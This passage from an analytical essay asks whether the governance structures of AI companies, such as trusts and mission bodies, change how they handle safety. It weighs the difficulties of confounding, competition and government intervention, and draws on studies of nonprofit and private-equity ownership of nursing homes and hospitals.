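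Mythos is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic will restrict a product over a serious danger, at least when doing so costs it relatively little, but poor evidence that the trust or the board made it do so. A better test would be a model that was cheap to run, about to lose its market to a rival, and dangerous in a way that was less obvious to customers.

### What makes governance hard to isolate

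The small number of companies mainly prevents any adjustment for other differences between them, such as country, age, size and the danger of their models. Companies with less capable models, for example, have less reason to hold anything back. Chance alone is not a very convincing explanation of the rankings. If governance made no difference and the order of the five companies in the first table were random, the two with mission bodies would take the top two places one time in ten. Among the nine companies in the index, this would happen one time in 36.

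A harder problem is that the founders chose both the structure and the policy. Anthropic's founders wanted a company that took catastrophic risk seriously, so they set up a trust, wrote a scaling policy and hired people who shared their concerns. These would appear together even if the trust had no effect. A structure that outsiders imposed on an unwilling company would be more informative. The attorneys general came closest to imposing one when they set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, but OpenAI had been founded as a nonprofit with a safety mission, and its safety committee already existed.

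Competition, however, pushes companies with different structures to behave alike. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have each supported some kind of slowdown, but none has offered to go first. Mowshowitz found the same position in Anthropic's prospectus, along with a warning to investors that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. If companies overseen by a trust, a foundation and a listed parent all take this position, their boards probably have less influence than their competitors on whether they slow down.

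Government intervention also makes companies' conduct more alike. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, before releasing it publicly on July 9. Someone counting held-back models would credit OpenAI with one more, even though the government had asked for the limit. Outside auditing may soon stop distinguishing companies too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

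Secrecy makes these problems worse by hiding directors' private successes and by skewing comparisons based on disclosure. Companies that disclose more look better in these comparisons, but a mission body may make a company more open without making its models safer. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the index that have published a whistleblower policy, which is evidence of their openness but weaker evidence of what happens to employees who use the policy.

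### Nursing homes and hospitals

Health care, unlike the AI industry, has thousands of organisations that do similar work for owners with different aims. Some nursing homes and hospitals are nonprofits. Others belong to for-profit companies, including private equity firms, which buy businesses, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within several years. Residents with dementia and their families can't easily judge the quality of care, just as users of an AI system can't easily judge its safety.

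*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The rest were mixed. In the pooled results, nonprofits had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, which develop when patients aren't moved often enough. Nonprofits also did better on physical restraint use and inspectors' findings, but those differences could have been due to chance.

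These studies mostly compared existing homes, so they have the same weakness as comparisons of AI companies. Nonprofits may attract different residents or operate in richer areas. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues, 2024) dealt with part of this problem in a study of private equity in American nursing homes. Patients usually choose a home nearby, and how close they live to a home owned by private equity has little to do with how ill they are. The study used these differences in distance to separate the owner's effect from differences between patients. For short-stay patients whose choice depended on distance, going to a home owned by private equity raised the death rate during the stay and the following 90 days by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined.

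The correction made a large difference because homes owned by private equity had healthier patients on average. A simple comparison would have made their owners look better than they were. An AI company could likewise look better than it is if it had few incidents only because its models were too weak to cause them.

The evidence from hospitals is more mixed. Devereaux, Choi and colleagues (2002) combined 15 observational studies covering more than 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients, and found that adults in private for-profit hospitals had a 2% higher risk of death than those in private nonprofit ones. A difference of that size would matter across a country, but patients and inspectors could not detect it in a single hospital.

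*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) followed 51 American hospitals before and after private equity firms bought them and compared them with 259 similar hospitals. Conditions that patients acquired in hospital, such as infections and injuries from falls, rose by about 25% relative to the comparison group, or 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, perhaps because the acquired hospitals treated younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere. The before-and-after design removes the effect of lasting differences between hospitals, but private equity firms might have picked hospitals that were about to change anyway.

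Converting to for-profit status has not always made hospital care worse. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that converted with 631 that did not. The converted hospitals improved their finances more, and conversion was not associated with a change in death rates.

### What the health care evidence implies for AI companies

The health care studies are some evidence that owners' aims can affect safety. They also suggest that the strength of the financial pressure matters more than legal form. Private equity ownership had larger measured effects than for-profit status in general, and conversion alone had no visible effect on deaths. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the pressure on an AI company's board from how much the company has promised to pay suppliers, how soon it needs new capital and how much stock its executives hold than from whether it is a PBC or has a nonprofit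 parent.

The studies also suggest where to look for early signs of a difference. In nursing homes, ownership affected staffing as well as deaths, and staffing is easier to count. The equivalents at an AI company would be how many people test its models, how much computing power they get and how long they have before a launch. Companies could publish these figures every year without revealing how to build a weapon or break into a network.

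Ownership could matter more in AI than in health care. A neglected resident is the nursing home's own customer, whereas an AI disaster could kill people who have never used the product, so a profit-seeking AI company has even less reason to prevent the harm. However, a charity that runs a nursing home has no shareholders, while OpenAI and Anthropic are investor-funded businesses with mission bodies above them. Their conduct may fall somewhere between that of a nonprofit and an ordinary company, and the health care studies can't show where.

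The hospital figures also show why such research needs a large sample. A hospital with 5,000 Medicare stays a year would have seen only about two extra cases annually, too few for its staff to attribute to the new owner. If each AI company had four serious incidents a year and a commercially oriented board raised that number by 25%, the difference would be one incident a year, which could just as easily result from chance or more honest public reporting.
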